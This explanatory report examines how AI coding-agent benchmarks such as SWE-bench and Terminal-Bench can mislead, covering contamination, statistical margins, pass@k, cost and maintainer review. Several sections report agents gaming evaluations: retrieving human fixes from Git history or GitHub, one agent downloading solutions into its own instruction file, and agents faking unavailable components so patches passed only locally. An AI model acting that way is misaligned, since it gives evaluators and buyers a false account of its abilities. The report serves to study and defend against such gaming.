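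A more informative check compares tasks that a model has probably seen with tasks that it probably hasn't. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a simple version by Liang and colleagues, who asked models to name the file that needed editing without showing them the project. Accuracy reached 76% on SWE-bench and 53% on projects outside it. The gap suggests that the models were familiar with SWE-bench, but naming a file is only a small part of fixing a bug.

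Wu and colleagues estimated the effect on resolve rates. They checked two things for each model and task:

- **Did the model train on the project?** They gave the model the beginnings of code snippets that recur in the project, each followed by a word that is rare elsewhere and hard to guess. If the model supplied the missing word far more often than it would for unfamiliar projects, they concluded that it had trained on this one.
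- **Was the fix in the copy it trained on?** They looked for the fix in the last version of the project before the model's training cutoff, because training sets usually include recent copies.

They counted a task as contaminated if both answers were yes, and recalculated each agent's score on the remaining tasks. The method worked well on three open models whose training data is public. They measured the effect as a relative fall:

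relative fall = 1 − (resolve rate on the remaining tasks ÷ resolve rate on all tasks)

The ten best entries on SWE-bench Verified as of October 2025 scored between 5.2% and 11.8% lower, in relative terms, on the 174 remaining tasks than on all 500. The leading agent, TRAE, fell 4.1 points, from 78.8% (394 tasks solved) to 74.7% (130 solved). OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 fell the most, by 8.3 points, from 70.4% to 62.1%.

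Part of this drop occurs because the remaining tasks are harder, not because of memory. Tasks that would take a developer one to four hours make up 8.4% of the full benchmark but 14.4% of the remainder. Reweighting the remaining tasks to match the original mix of difficulty leaves a drop of about 1 point for TRAE and 5 for OpenHands. Wu and colleagues conclude that memory matters most on these longer tasks, where every top-ten entry fell by at least 20%. That is plausible, but at most 25 such tasks remained, so a single task changes an entry's score on them by at least 4 points.

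The estimate may also be too low. Most of the fixes date from before 2023, and nearly all the leading models had training cutoffs in 2024 or later. The "clean" tasks are therefore mostly old ones whose fixes developers have since rewritten, and a model could still have seen the original pull request or an older copy of the project. A few points is the best available guess for the leading agents of 2025, but the true effect could be larger.

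The effect has shrunk over time. Scores fell by 42.5% for a model from 2023 and by 5.2% for one from 2025, and Wu and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to better generalisation. Higher scores may also explain some of the change, since memory can add little to the score of an agent that already solves most tasks. On the Java part of Multi-SWE-bench, where the best entry solved under a third of the tasks, scores fell by as much as 55.9%.

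Seven of the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified used Claude 4 models, and their scores all fell by 7% to 12% despite their different harnesses. Contamination therefore seems to come mostly from the model, and Devin, Droid and Kiro probably get it from the models they use. But an agent can still fail a task when its model has seen the fix. There were 30 tasks that all ten agents failed even though the fix was probably in their training data, and on 16 of those they had not located the faulty code.

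Anthropic has tested whether its newer models score higher because they memorised the answers. *Benchmark Contamination*, a summary of the company's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a filter that removes tasks showing signs of memorisation. Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead over the other models however strict the filter was. This is stronger evidence for the ranking than for the scores themselves, and Anthropic ran the test itself.

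### Agents that look up the fix

A copy of a project made with Git, the standard system for tracking versions of code, normally contains every saved version. Resetting the files to an earlier date leaves the later versions, including the fix, stored in the copy. An agent with a command line can read them, and an agent with internet access can find the fix on GitHub.

Cognition guarded against both in 2024 by deleting the later history and checking Devin's successful runs by hand, which was manageable because the main test had only 79 of them. Cognition reported no copying.

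*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) notes that the official SWE-bench environments had left the human fixes in place, a fault the benchmark's team later corrected. SWE-Bench Pro had the same fault. Leaving fixes in place can also affect training, because a model that earns rewards by finding them may learn to look for them. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes an audit of one set of training tasks from which the later project history had been removed. In 24 of the 66 sessions, the model fetched the project or the fix from GitHub instead.

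Several groups have measured how often agents do this in tests. Datacurve's May 2026 audit looked for it in SWE-Bench Pro runs, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. Shi gave figures for attempts in a talk that AI Engineer wrote up. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit by Cursor, which makes a code editor and a coding model called Composer. In that audit, an AI auditor read 731 SWE-Bench Pro runs without knowing which had passed. Rajendhran's *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench* reports an audit by Superconductor, which sells a workspace for coding agents, using ten pull requests from the company's own code. *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, an October 2026 revision of the benchmark, counts how many runs contacted code-hosting sites when the internet was open.

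| Audit | Model | What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datacurve | Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | Passed by reading the fix | Over 12% for each model |
| Shi's talk | Claude Opus 4.6 | Tried to recover the fix from project history | 25%, total not stated |
| Shi's talk | Claude Opus 4.7 | Same | 18%, total not stated |
| Shi's talk | Gemini models | Same | About 1%, total not stated |
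| Shi's talk | GPT models | Same | None, total not stated |
| Cursor | Claude Opus 4.8 | Found the fix online | 57% of 731 |
| Cursor | Claude Opus 4.8 | Found the fix in project history | 9% of 731 |
| Superconductor | Grok 4.5 | Retrieved the fix | 20 of 30 |
| Superconductor | All agents tested | Retrieved the fix | 49 of 339 |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Claude Opus 5 | Contacted a code-hosting site | 32 of 642 |

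Some of these samples are small. Datacurve made 90 SWE-Bench Pro runs per configuration, so 12% is about 11 runs. The rates also depend on the setup. Jain found more attempts when the instructions told the model to work without stopping. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), four Qwen models all scored higher on SWE-Bench Pro when the prompt included explicit Git instructions and the later history remained available. Shi saw no attempts by GPT models, but Rajendhran counted 16 contaminated runs by GPT-5.6 models in Codex.

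An agent can sometimes work out that a fix exists. Jain describes a task based on a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing data, in which the test machine had a newer copy of jq installed. When the agent couldn't reproduce the bug, it inferred that the developers had already fixed it and started looking for the fix. That would be sensible in ordinary work, but customers usually want help with bugs that nobody has fixed yet, so points earned this way are unlikely to reflect how well the agent would do for them.

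Cursor measured how many points came from these sources by rerunning the models with the later history removed and internet access limited to sites that supply software packages. The table below includes SWE-bench Multilingual, which applies the SWE-bench method to other programming languages.

| Benchmark | Model | Open | Closed | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
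| SWE-Bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

On Multilingual, Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.7 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.6, so most of the apparent progress came from looking up answers. Cursor has a reason to criticise public benchmarks, because it sells a product and prefers its own private benchmark. But its own model had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro, which makes the result more credible.

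Scores drop much less than the lookup rates would suggest. Cursor's auditor found that 63% of Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-Bench Pro, or about 400 tasks, relied on a retrieved fix. Removing all of those from the score would leave about 32%, yet the model scored 73% with access closed, so it could apparently solve roughly three-quarters of those tasks unaided. Similarly, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports that a leading model copied the human fix on 351 solved tasks and still solved 237 of them with GitHub blocked. Being able to solve tasks without the lookup may also explain why Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on SWE-Bench Pro in Cursor's test, even though Shi had seen it search the history so often.

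The largest reported change comes from *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, a separate 2026 repair of the benchmark by Pujun Zheng and colleagues. According to *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, after they blocked code-hosting sites and hid leftover test files, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 of its failures became passes. The net loss was 171 tasks, or about 23 percentage points if the comparison covered all 731 public tasks. Random variation would produce similar numbers of changes in both directions, so most of the loss must have a real cause.

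Lost answers may not explain all of a drop in score. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) notes that some issues contain links and images that an agent needs the web to open. Its evaluators blocked the web anyway because they considered leaks the bigger problem. They also disabled commands that display project history or, where they couldn't, failed any run that used them. Failing every such run can be far too strict. All 339 of Superconductor's runs used Git commands, most commonly the one that lists past changes, but only 49 retrieved the solution.

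### Submitters who supply the answer

When a leaderboard accepts outside results, the people running the test may have a stake in the score. In 2026, Terminal-Bench announced decisions on three agents, none of which was Devin, Q Developer or Droid.

The program file for OB-1, an agent from OpenBlock Labs, contained encrypted solutions to Terminal-Bench tasks. The Terminal-Bench team removed OB-1 from the leaderboard, and OpenBlock apologised publicly. OpenBlock had also broken the benchmark's rules earlier, though less seriously. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) explains that the company had given every task 30 minutes, when most had a limit of five, which lengthened the limit on 75 of the 80 tasks. OpenBlock said it hadn't known that this was against the rules, and the team accepted that it had acted in good faith. OpenBlock resubmitted with the correct limits,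 and OB-1 was back in first place a day after the team made the problem public.

QuantFlow had uploaded each task's tests along with its agent, Pilot. The company said this happened by accident when it adapted its internal testing code for the submission. The team removed Pilot but invited QuantFlow to resubmit, which suggests they found the explanation plausible. However, the effect on the score could be the same even if the upload was accidental.

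ForgeCode's agent begins each task by writing itself a file of instructions. In several runs, it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in that file. The Terminal-Bench team changed the scores for those runs to zero but did not remove the agent, and its notice included no explanation from ForgeCode. The team classed this as reward hacking, meaning that the agent exploited a loophole to pass without showing the skill the task measures. It uses "cheating" only when the submitter changes the benchmark to gain an advantage or gives the agent information about specific tasks.

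The team then tightened the rules:

- Submitters must provide a log of every passing run.
- An AI judge checks all of these runs, and a run that involved reward hacking scores zero. Submitters can challenge the decision, and the team promised to publish the judge so that they can check their own runs first.
- The team removes a submission immediately if it finds cheating, and decides case by case whether the company may submit again.

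Logs would expose a downloaded solution like ForgeCode's. They are less reliable for detecting solutions hidden in a program file, because the submitter controls the program and may control what it records. The team also runs automatic checks on settings and relies on the community to spot cheating afterward. Other benchmarks are vulnerable too. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built an automated system that found ways to score highly on many popular agent benchmarks without doing the tasks.

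### What each remedy costs

Evaluators can remove a project's later history and block internet access while keeping the tasks, tests and results public. But these measures don't stop a model from recalling fixes it saw in training. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* with only the connection to the model left open. The projects and their fixes were public before the model's release, so nobody can tell how much of that score comes from memorisation. Blocking access also led some agents to make fake versions of software components they couldn't download. These passed in the agents' own workspaces but failed when the graders applied the patches to a clean copy.

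Private tasks guard against memorized answers better, provided that the code has never been public. They can also reduce the need to restrict the agent. Jain explains that Cursor prefers benchmarks built from non-public code, such as its own CursorBench, partly because agents can then use their tools as they would in real work. However, outsiders have to trust the company. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency's blog, complains that Cursor has not disclosed the number of tasks, the tasks themselves or the harness, so nobody else can reproduce a score. Outsiders also can't check for the kinds of faulty tests that audits found in public benchmarks. Cognition keeps its FrontierCode tasks private too. Using private code doesn't prevent leaks during the test. Superconductor used its own code, but the agents could still find the merged solutions in its Git history. After the company blocked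 access to them, its top-ranked agent, Grok 4.5 in Cursor, fell to eighth.

Newly written tasks have no earlier fix for a model to remember, even if the tasks are public. Datacurve took this approach with DeepSWE, and in July 2026 OpenAI also called for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models. Writing such tasks is expensive, and the advantage fades once the tasks and solutions are online, because later models may train on them. OpenAI suggests password protection and canary strings, distinctive markers that let developers filter a benchmark out of their training data. Passwords make the tasks less open, and canary strings only work if every model developer cooperates.

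Published run logs let outsiders check how an agent reached its answer. They are good evidence of whether the agent looked up a fix, but much less useful for detecting whether it remembered one, since a remembered fix can look the same as one the agent worked out. The US standards agency NIST warns that manual review of logs can be too slow and that spot checks may miss rare cheating, so it recommends using AI tools to help. Publishing logs also reveals some of a vendor's prompts and methods, and the logs of successful runs contain solutions that could end up in later models' training data.

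Independent evaluators can rerun a benchmark with safeguards against looking up the answer. Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified with no network access and removes all project history after the date of the issue. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, took similar precautions in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. GPT-5.4 scored 54.7% in Codex, compared with the 57.7% OpenAI had reported, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% in Terminus 2, compared with the 53.4% Anthropic had reported. The developers' scores therefore don't seem to have depended much on lookups, although the Opus comparison may also reflect a difference in harness. CAIS warns that its precautions may be incomplete and that stronger models may find other ways around them.

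Such reruns are harder to arrange for a commercial agent than for a model. When a product runs on the vendor's servers, as Devin can, an outside evaluator can't easily cut off its internet access or inspect the files stored with it. The vendor would have to supply a version that the evaluator can run in a closed environment, or let the evaluator inspect its servers.

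## Deciding whether one score beats another

Even when the tests are sound and neither agent had the answers, one agent can outscore another by chance. The benchmark may happen to include more tasks that suit the higher-scoring agent, or that agent may have had a lucky run. Simple arithmetic shows how large a lead must be to make chance an unlikely explanation.

### The margin on a score

A resolve rate measured on n tasks has a standard error, which is the typical size of its random error. With the resolve rate written as a fraction p:

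standard error = √[p × (1 − p) / n]

The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error. A score falls within that distance of the true value about 95% of the time.

Devin solved 79 of 570 tasks in March 2024, so p is 0.1386, the standard error is 1.45 points and the margin is 2.8 points. This treats the 570 tasks as a sample from an unlimited supply of similar ones. The margin is a little smaller for estimating Devin's score on the full benchmark of 2,294 tasks, because Devin had already attempted a quarter of them. Multiplying by √[(2,294 − 570) / (2,294 − 1)], or 0.87, reduces the margin to 2.5 points, so Devin would probably have scored between 11.4% and 16.3% on the full benchmark.

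The same formula gives a margin of error for the other vendors' claims. If an agent attempted every task in a benchmark, its score on that benchmark has no sampling error, so the margin applies to its expected score on similar tasks outside the benchmark.

| Claim | Tasks | Score | 95% margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devin, March 2024 | 570 | 13.86% | 2.8 |
| Q Developer, spring 2024 | 2,294 | 13.82% | 1.4 |
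| Droid, June 2024 | 2,294 | 19.27% | 1.6 |
| Q Developer, September 2024 | 2,294 | 19.75% | 1.6 |
| Q Developer, April 2025 | 500 | 66% | 4.2 |
| Droid, September 2025 | 80 | 58.75% | up to 10.8 |

The margin of error on the difference between two scores is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. In September, Amazon's 19.75% led Factory's 19.27% by 0.48 points, or about 11 tasks. The margin on that difference is 2.3 points, so Amazon's lead could easily have been luck. Comparing the agents task by task, as a later section does, would narrow the margin. Factory's 5.5-point lead over Amazon's spring agent was well outside its margin of 2.1 points.

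Droid led Claude Code by 15.6 points in 2025, but with only 80 tasks, the margin of error on that difference could be as large as 15 points. Factory ran each task five times, which narrows the margin somewhat. Droid was probably better on tasks of this kind, but the size of its lead is very uncertain.

A lead larger than the margin of error may still have nothing to do with the quality of the agent. Factory let its 2024 agent choose among up to three patches with no time limit, and Amazon's agent came out three months later with a model that AWS did not name. Testing both agents on many more tasks would nearly eliminate random error but would not remove these differences. More recently, OpenAI reported 88.0% for GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while Anthropic measured about 81% for the same model in mini-SWE-agent (R&D World, *Agentic coding benchmark*, 2026). That gap is about three times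 the margin of error usually reported with such scores.

### Variation between runs

An agent's score can also change when it runs the same tasks again. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 configurations of model, harness and temperature ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of each token is. Each configuration's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. For instance, Mistral's Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in a small harness, with single runs ranging from 61.8% to 65.0%.

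Runs still varied with the temperature set to zero, which should in theory make a model repeat itself exactly. Small rounding differences in the computing hardware can occasionally change a token. On one Django task, two runs of a Qwen model at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first searched a single file and later inserted its code in the wrong place, which broke the syntax. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

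Smaller improvements take many more runs to confirm. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs (the median in these experiments), each agent needs about 2 runs to have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of 5 points, 9 runs for 2 points and 36 runs for 1 point. The models tested were much weaker than today's best, so the exact numbers may not carry over, but a lead of 1 or 2 points from a single run is weak evidence that any agent is better.

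Repeating runs doesn't make up for having too few tasks. For Devstral-2, the formula above gives a margin of 4.2 points for one run on 500 tasks. Ten runs would reduce it only to about 3.7, because most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the benchmark.

### Tasks from the same project

The formula also assumes that results on different tasks are independent, but results on tasks from the same project tend to be correlated. SWE-bench has 386 tasks from SymPy, according to Willison, in addition to Django's 850, so these two projects supply more than half the benchmark.

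Statisticians correct for this with a design effect, which multiplies the squared standard error by roughly

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here ρ is the correlation between results on two tasks from the same project, and m is the average number of tasks per project, weighted toward large projects. For SWE-bench, m is about 451. If ρ were only 0.01, the squared error would be 5.5 times as large, and the margin on Amazon's 19.75% would grow from 1.6 to 3.8 percentage points. The value 0.01 is only illustrative, but even a correlation this weak matters when m is so large.

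The correction matters a great deal to a company that wants to predict how an agent will do on its own code. SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks come from only 12 projects, so for that purpose they are closer to 12 pieces of evidence than 2,294. The correction isn't needed if the question is only how an agent does on those 12 projects.

### What leaderboard margins cover

Terminal-Bench's leaderboards show a margin of error beside each score, but it covers only part of the uncertainty. On Terminal-Bench 2.1 in July 2026, Codex CLI with GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% ± 2.2 and Claude Code with Claude Fable 5 scored 83.1% ± 2.0, based on five runs of each task. The margin of error on the difference is 3.0 points, so the 0.3-point gap between first and second place does not show which agent is better.

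These margins are also too small to cover uncertainty from the choice of tasks. With 89 tasks and five runs of each, a margin that treated the tasks as a sample would be at least 3.5 points for GPT-5.5 and could be as high as 7.7. According to Snorkel AI's copy of the Terminal-Bench 4.0 table, the margins there reflect variation between runs. Such margins help in judging whether a rerun on the same tasks would change the order, but not whether the order would hold on new tasks.

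A post on the forum LessWrong, *Terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, recalculated the uncertainty in version 2.0 scores by treating the tasks as a sample. It found that 24 of the 25 pairs of neighbouring agents in the ranking were too close to separate. Treating all 52,104 attempts as independent would have roughly halved the width of the uncertainty intervals and made many of these gaps look more meaningful than they are. But the analysis could separate 77% of all 325 pairs, so an agent near the top is very likely better at these tasks than one near the bottom.

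Checking whether two intervals overlap is a slightly too strict test for a difference between two scores. In Snorkel AI's archived copy of the 2.0 leaderboard, the first entry has 84.7% ± 2.1 and the seventh has 80.2% ± 2.6. The intervals overlap a little, but the 4.5-point difference is larger than the two scores' combined margin of 3.3 points.

### One attempt, five attempts and the best setting

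A vendor can raise a score without improving the agent by counting a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. Suppose an agent attempts a task m times and succeeds c times. The chance that at least one of k attempts, picked at random from the m, is a success is

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Take a task that the agent solved in 3 of 10 runs. Its pass@1 is 0.30. There are 252 ways to pick five of the ten runs, and 21 of them contain only failures, so its pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 0.92. The benchmark's pass@5 is the average over all its tasks.

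Devstral-2's results on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified look very different depending on the measure:

| Measure | Score | Tasks, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt succeeds (pass@1) | 63.5% | 318 |
| At least one of five succeeds (pass@5) | 76.2% | 381 |
| All five succeed | 49.1% | 246 |

Allowing five attempts raised the score by only 12.7 points, because the agent failed many tasks almost every time. If it had the same 63.5% chance on every task, five attempts would solve more than 99% of them. As with Factory's 2024 results, the score for several attempts overstates what a customer would get. Someone who plans to run the agent unattended might care more about the 49.1%.

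The gap can be much smaller for a strong agent. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 three times on each of 21 tasks for the web framework Ruby on Rails. The agent passed 58 of the 63 runs (92%) and passed 20 of the 21 tasks at least once (95%).

Choosing the best of several settings has a similar effect and is harder to spot. Suppose a vendor tries five equally good prompts, each with a true score of 70% and a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The highest of the five scores will average about 71.7%, and the highest of ten would average about 72.3%. The vendor may sincerely believe it has found a better prompt. Rerunning the chosen prompt and reporting the new score would remove the bias.

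An agent's score can vary enough between runs to change its ranking. Willison analysed 27 submissions to Terminal-Bench 2.0 in February 2026. The agent CodeBrain-1, using GPT-5.3-Codex, scored between 67.4% and 74.2% over five runs. Its average of 70.5% put it seventh, but its best run alone would have put it fifth. Droid's scores varied less with the same model, ranging from 76.4% to 78.7% over five runs.

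Some leaderboard summaries also select the best results. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page charts every submission but lists only the best-scoring agent for each model, so a model that many companies have tried gets more chances at a high score. The leaderboard described in Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*, a benchmark of 34 very long tasks, instead ranks models by the average of five runs and also gives the best and worst. For DeepSWE, Epoch AI charts pass@1 and includes pass@4 and the margin between runs in the downloadable data.

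### Saturation and the new versions of Terminal-Bench

A benchmark becomes saturated when the leading systems score so high that it no longer separates them. A single task also can't separate agents if they all pass it or all fail it. In Willison's data, agents recovered a secret from a project's Git history in 121 of 123 attempts and never compiled the game Doom for an old type of processor, so neither task could help anyone choose between the top agents. A task about removing secrets from a project was far more useful, since the stronger agents passed it 89% of the time and the weaker ones 10%.

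Codesota's *Terminal-Bench 2* shows the record on version 2.0 climbing from 64.9% in late 2025 to 82.0% in April 2026. The Terminal-Bench team responded with version 3.0 in July. Terminal-Bench published scores on both 2.1 and 3.0 for six models:

| Model | Version 2.1 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 79.3% | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 21.1% |
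| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 14.6% |

Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 grew from 4.9 points on version 2.1 to 12.7 on version 3.0. The models had not changed, so Fable's score fell 50 points because the tasks were harder, and its lead grew because the new test had more room to separate the two models. Version 3.0 has fewer tasks, which increases the margin of error for new tasks by about a quarter, but the lead grew by a factor of 2.6. Grok 4.5 went from just ahead of Opus 4.8 on 2.1 to 3.3 points behind it on 3.0, which is another reason not to rely on small leads on a saturated benchmark.

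The 74 tasks in version 3.0 cover seven domains and include some well outside ordinary programming, such as producing a chip design, a formal proof or a musical score. Before accepting a task, the team ran leading agents on it, along with an agent that tried to cheat. Agents can use the internet while they work but are told not to look for solutions. The grader runs in a separate container and keeps the agent's output, so the team can regrade old attempts after correcting a test.

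Terminal-Bench 4.0 followed in August with 66 tasks. The team removed eight tasks: two that were saturated, two that models refused to do, two with public solutions, and two with quality or compatibility problems. It counted a task as saturated only if every model in the latest generation of every family solved it in all five attempts. It also fixed 19 tasks and recalibrated the time and computing limits.

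These changes reordered the leaders. GPT-5.6 Sol was 0.6 points ahead of Fable 5 on version 3.0 and 7.2 points behind it on 4.0. Fable may have gained from the longer time limit or from the removal of tasks that models refused, but the published scores don't separate the two causes.

Under the numbering system described earlier, such changes made the release 4.0 rather than 3.1. Version 4.1 keeps the same 66 tasks and changes only the grading. Older releases don't follow this system. Version 2.1 changed instructions and environments as well as tests, so it would get a new first number today.

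In late November 2026, Snorkel AI ranked an entry called Copilot Fusion first on Terminal-Bench 4.1 with 71.2%, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, both at 65.8%. At about the same time, Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*, which reports the company's own runs of version 4.0, ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first with 67.2%. Snorkel AI's list for 4.0 ranked Kimi third with 60.9%, behind Opus 5.5 with 64.8%. A vendor could therefore truthfully call either Kimi or Opus 5.5 the leader on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

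### Cost beside the score

On version 3.0, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34.4% in Codex and Fable 5 scored 33.8% in Claude Code. These resolve rates are practically equal, but Sol cost about 40% less and used about half as many tokens. A buyer who compared only resolve rates would miss that Sol was clearly the better deal for this work.

The 4.0 results from October 2026 have even larger differences. The costs are for the whole evaluation, with each model at the "max" effort setting.

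| Model | Harness | Score | Cost of the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | 64.8% | $4,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Code | 61.8% | $7,300 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 58.2% | $3,300 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Codex | 58.2% | $600 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 57.9% | $6,200 |

GPT-6.1 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score for less than a fifth of the cost. Sonnet 5.5 is from a cheaper tier than Opus 5.5 but cost more to run because it used more than twice as many tokens. The price per token is therefore a poor guide to the cost of a finished task.

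Whether the top score is worth paying for depends on the value of the extra tasks completed. If the reported costs cover five attempts at each of the 66 tasks, Sol succeeded 192 times at about $3 per success. Opus 5.5 succeeded 22 more times but cost $4,100 more, or nearly $190 per additional success. That is a good price if each additional success saves an engineer a day of work, but not if it saves only ten minutes.

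The harness also affects both the score and the cost per passed attempt. In Willison's data for version 2.0, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 63.5% in the Terminus 2 harness, at $1.05 per passed attempt, and 74.9% in Terminus-KIRA, at $2.16. The makers of Devin, Droid and Kiro set their own prices, so a buyer needs to know the product's price as well as the cost of its model.

### What "first on the leaderboard" means

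Droid had the highest score of the 27 submissions that Willison analysed on 27 February 2026, with 77.3% using GPT-5.3-Codex. The next agent, Simple-Codex, scored 75.6% with the same model. In Snorkel AI's later copy of the leaderboard, which has 142 entries, the same 77.3% ranks tenth because newer entries, several of them using newer models, scored higher.

Droid's first place also depended on the model. With GPT-5.3-Codex, it beat the basic Terminus 2 harness by almost 12 points, though only 6.5% of its attempts ended in an error, mostly timeouts, compared with 20.7% for Terminus 2. With Claude Opus 4.6, Droid scored 70.5%, behind two other agents using that model. Factory could still fairly say that its harness did well with both models.

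First place often lasts only weeks. Terminal-Bench announced a new record for Warp in June 2025, and Factory claimed the top position in September. The 4.0 results suggest the lead now changes even faster. Going by the models' release dates, Fable 5.1 would have taken first place on 1 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Astra led Fable 5.1 by 0.3 points, which is far inside the margin of error.

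Entry to the 2.0 leaderboard was voluntary, so a company whose agent did badly could choose not to submit it. The organisers could also remove a submission for cheating, so first place meant the best score among the entries that remained. None of the 23 entries in the October 2026 table for version 4.0 used Devin, Droid or Kiro.

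## Judging whether passing code would be accepted

Tests check what a program does, but maintainers also have to work with the code afterwards. They may send back a patch that passes every test if it duplicates an existing function or edits files unrelated to the bug. A patch is mergeable if its correctness, scope, tests and style are good enough for a maintainer to accept it. Two attempts to measure mergeability appeared in 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, paid maintainers to review agents' patches. Cognition had maintainers write down their standards in advance and built an automatic grader from those standards.

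### METR's review by maintainers

For its study, published in March 2026, METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email: two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from Epoch AI's runs of five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers reviewed 296 of the patches; 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed.

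METR uploaded each patch as a pull request to a private copy of the project, restored to its state at the time of the bug. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written it. They accepted it or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated its progress towards a mergeable solution. The projects' usual automatic checks could not run on such old code, so METR told the reviewers that the patches had passed a set of tests. METR also favoured the agents by asking reviewers to overlook missing tests, which nobody had told the agents to write, and by deleting debugging files that the agents had left behind.

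The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches without being told where they came from. The projects had merged all 47 in the past, but the reviewers accepted only 68%. Standards may have changed since then, and maintainers also simply disagree with one another. METR allowed for this by dividing the agents' results by the human figure:

adjusted merge rate = share of the agent's attempts that maintainers would merge ÷ 0.68

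An agent with a raw merge rate of 34% therefore gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

On average, the adjusted merge rate was 24.2 percentage points lower than the automatic test score. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that about 58% of attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR says maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches, even after allowing for their inconsistency, but the averages suggest a little over 40%.

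The adjustment is based on only 47 reviews, so the 68% has a margin of error of about 13 points. If the true acceptance rate for such human patches is 55%, the gap shrinks to about 16 points, and if it is 81%, the gap grows to about 30. METR's published intervals leave out this uncertainty, but the gap is substantial at either end of the range.

METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard. The agents' scores were still roughly half their test scores, so maintainers' fussiness over final details can't explain the whole gap.

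The main analysis assumes that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. Audits have found tests in SWE-bench Verified that reject valid code, so METR checked the assumption with the 31 failing patches, which covered 27 issues. The maintainers would have accepted a failing patch on only one of those issues. This supports the assumption, but with so few issues the true rate could be as high as 19%.

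### Reasons for rejection

METR sorted the rejections by main cause. Some patches did not fix the reported problem properly, and some broke other code. Both kinds are false passes, which better tests might have caught. Other patches worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards, which tests of behaviour would not catch.

The mix of faults differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without doing the main job. Claude Opus 4's merge rate was only slightly higher than 3.7's, but more of its rejected patches had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly in code quality. GPT-5 and Opus 4 had nearly the same resolve rate, passing the tests on 61 and 60 of the 95 tasks, but GPT-5's code quality was much weaker than that of the Anthropic models.

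METR found weaker evidence that the gap between test scores and merge rates was growing. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted merge rates (standard error 5.5), which is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). On scikit-learn, the trend went the other way. The study therefore doesn't establish that agents are improving faster at passing tests than at writing acceptable code.

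METR's study measures agents' first drafts. Each agent submitted one attempt and never saw the maintainer's comments, whereas a human contributor normally revises a patch after review. An agent might quickly fix a naming problem if somebody pointed it out, and better instructions might have prevented it. METR does not claim that agents are incapable of writing mergeable code. For a buyer, the results are a better guide to how much review and revision to expect than to how many tasks an agent could eventually finish.

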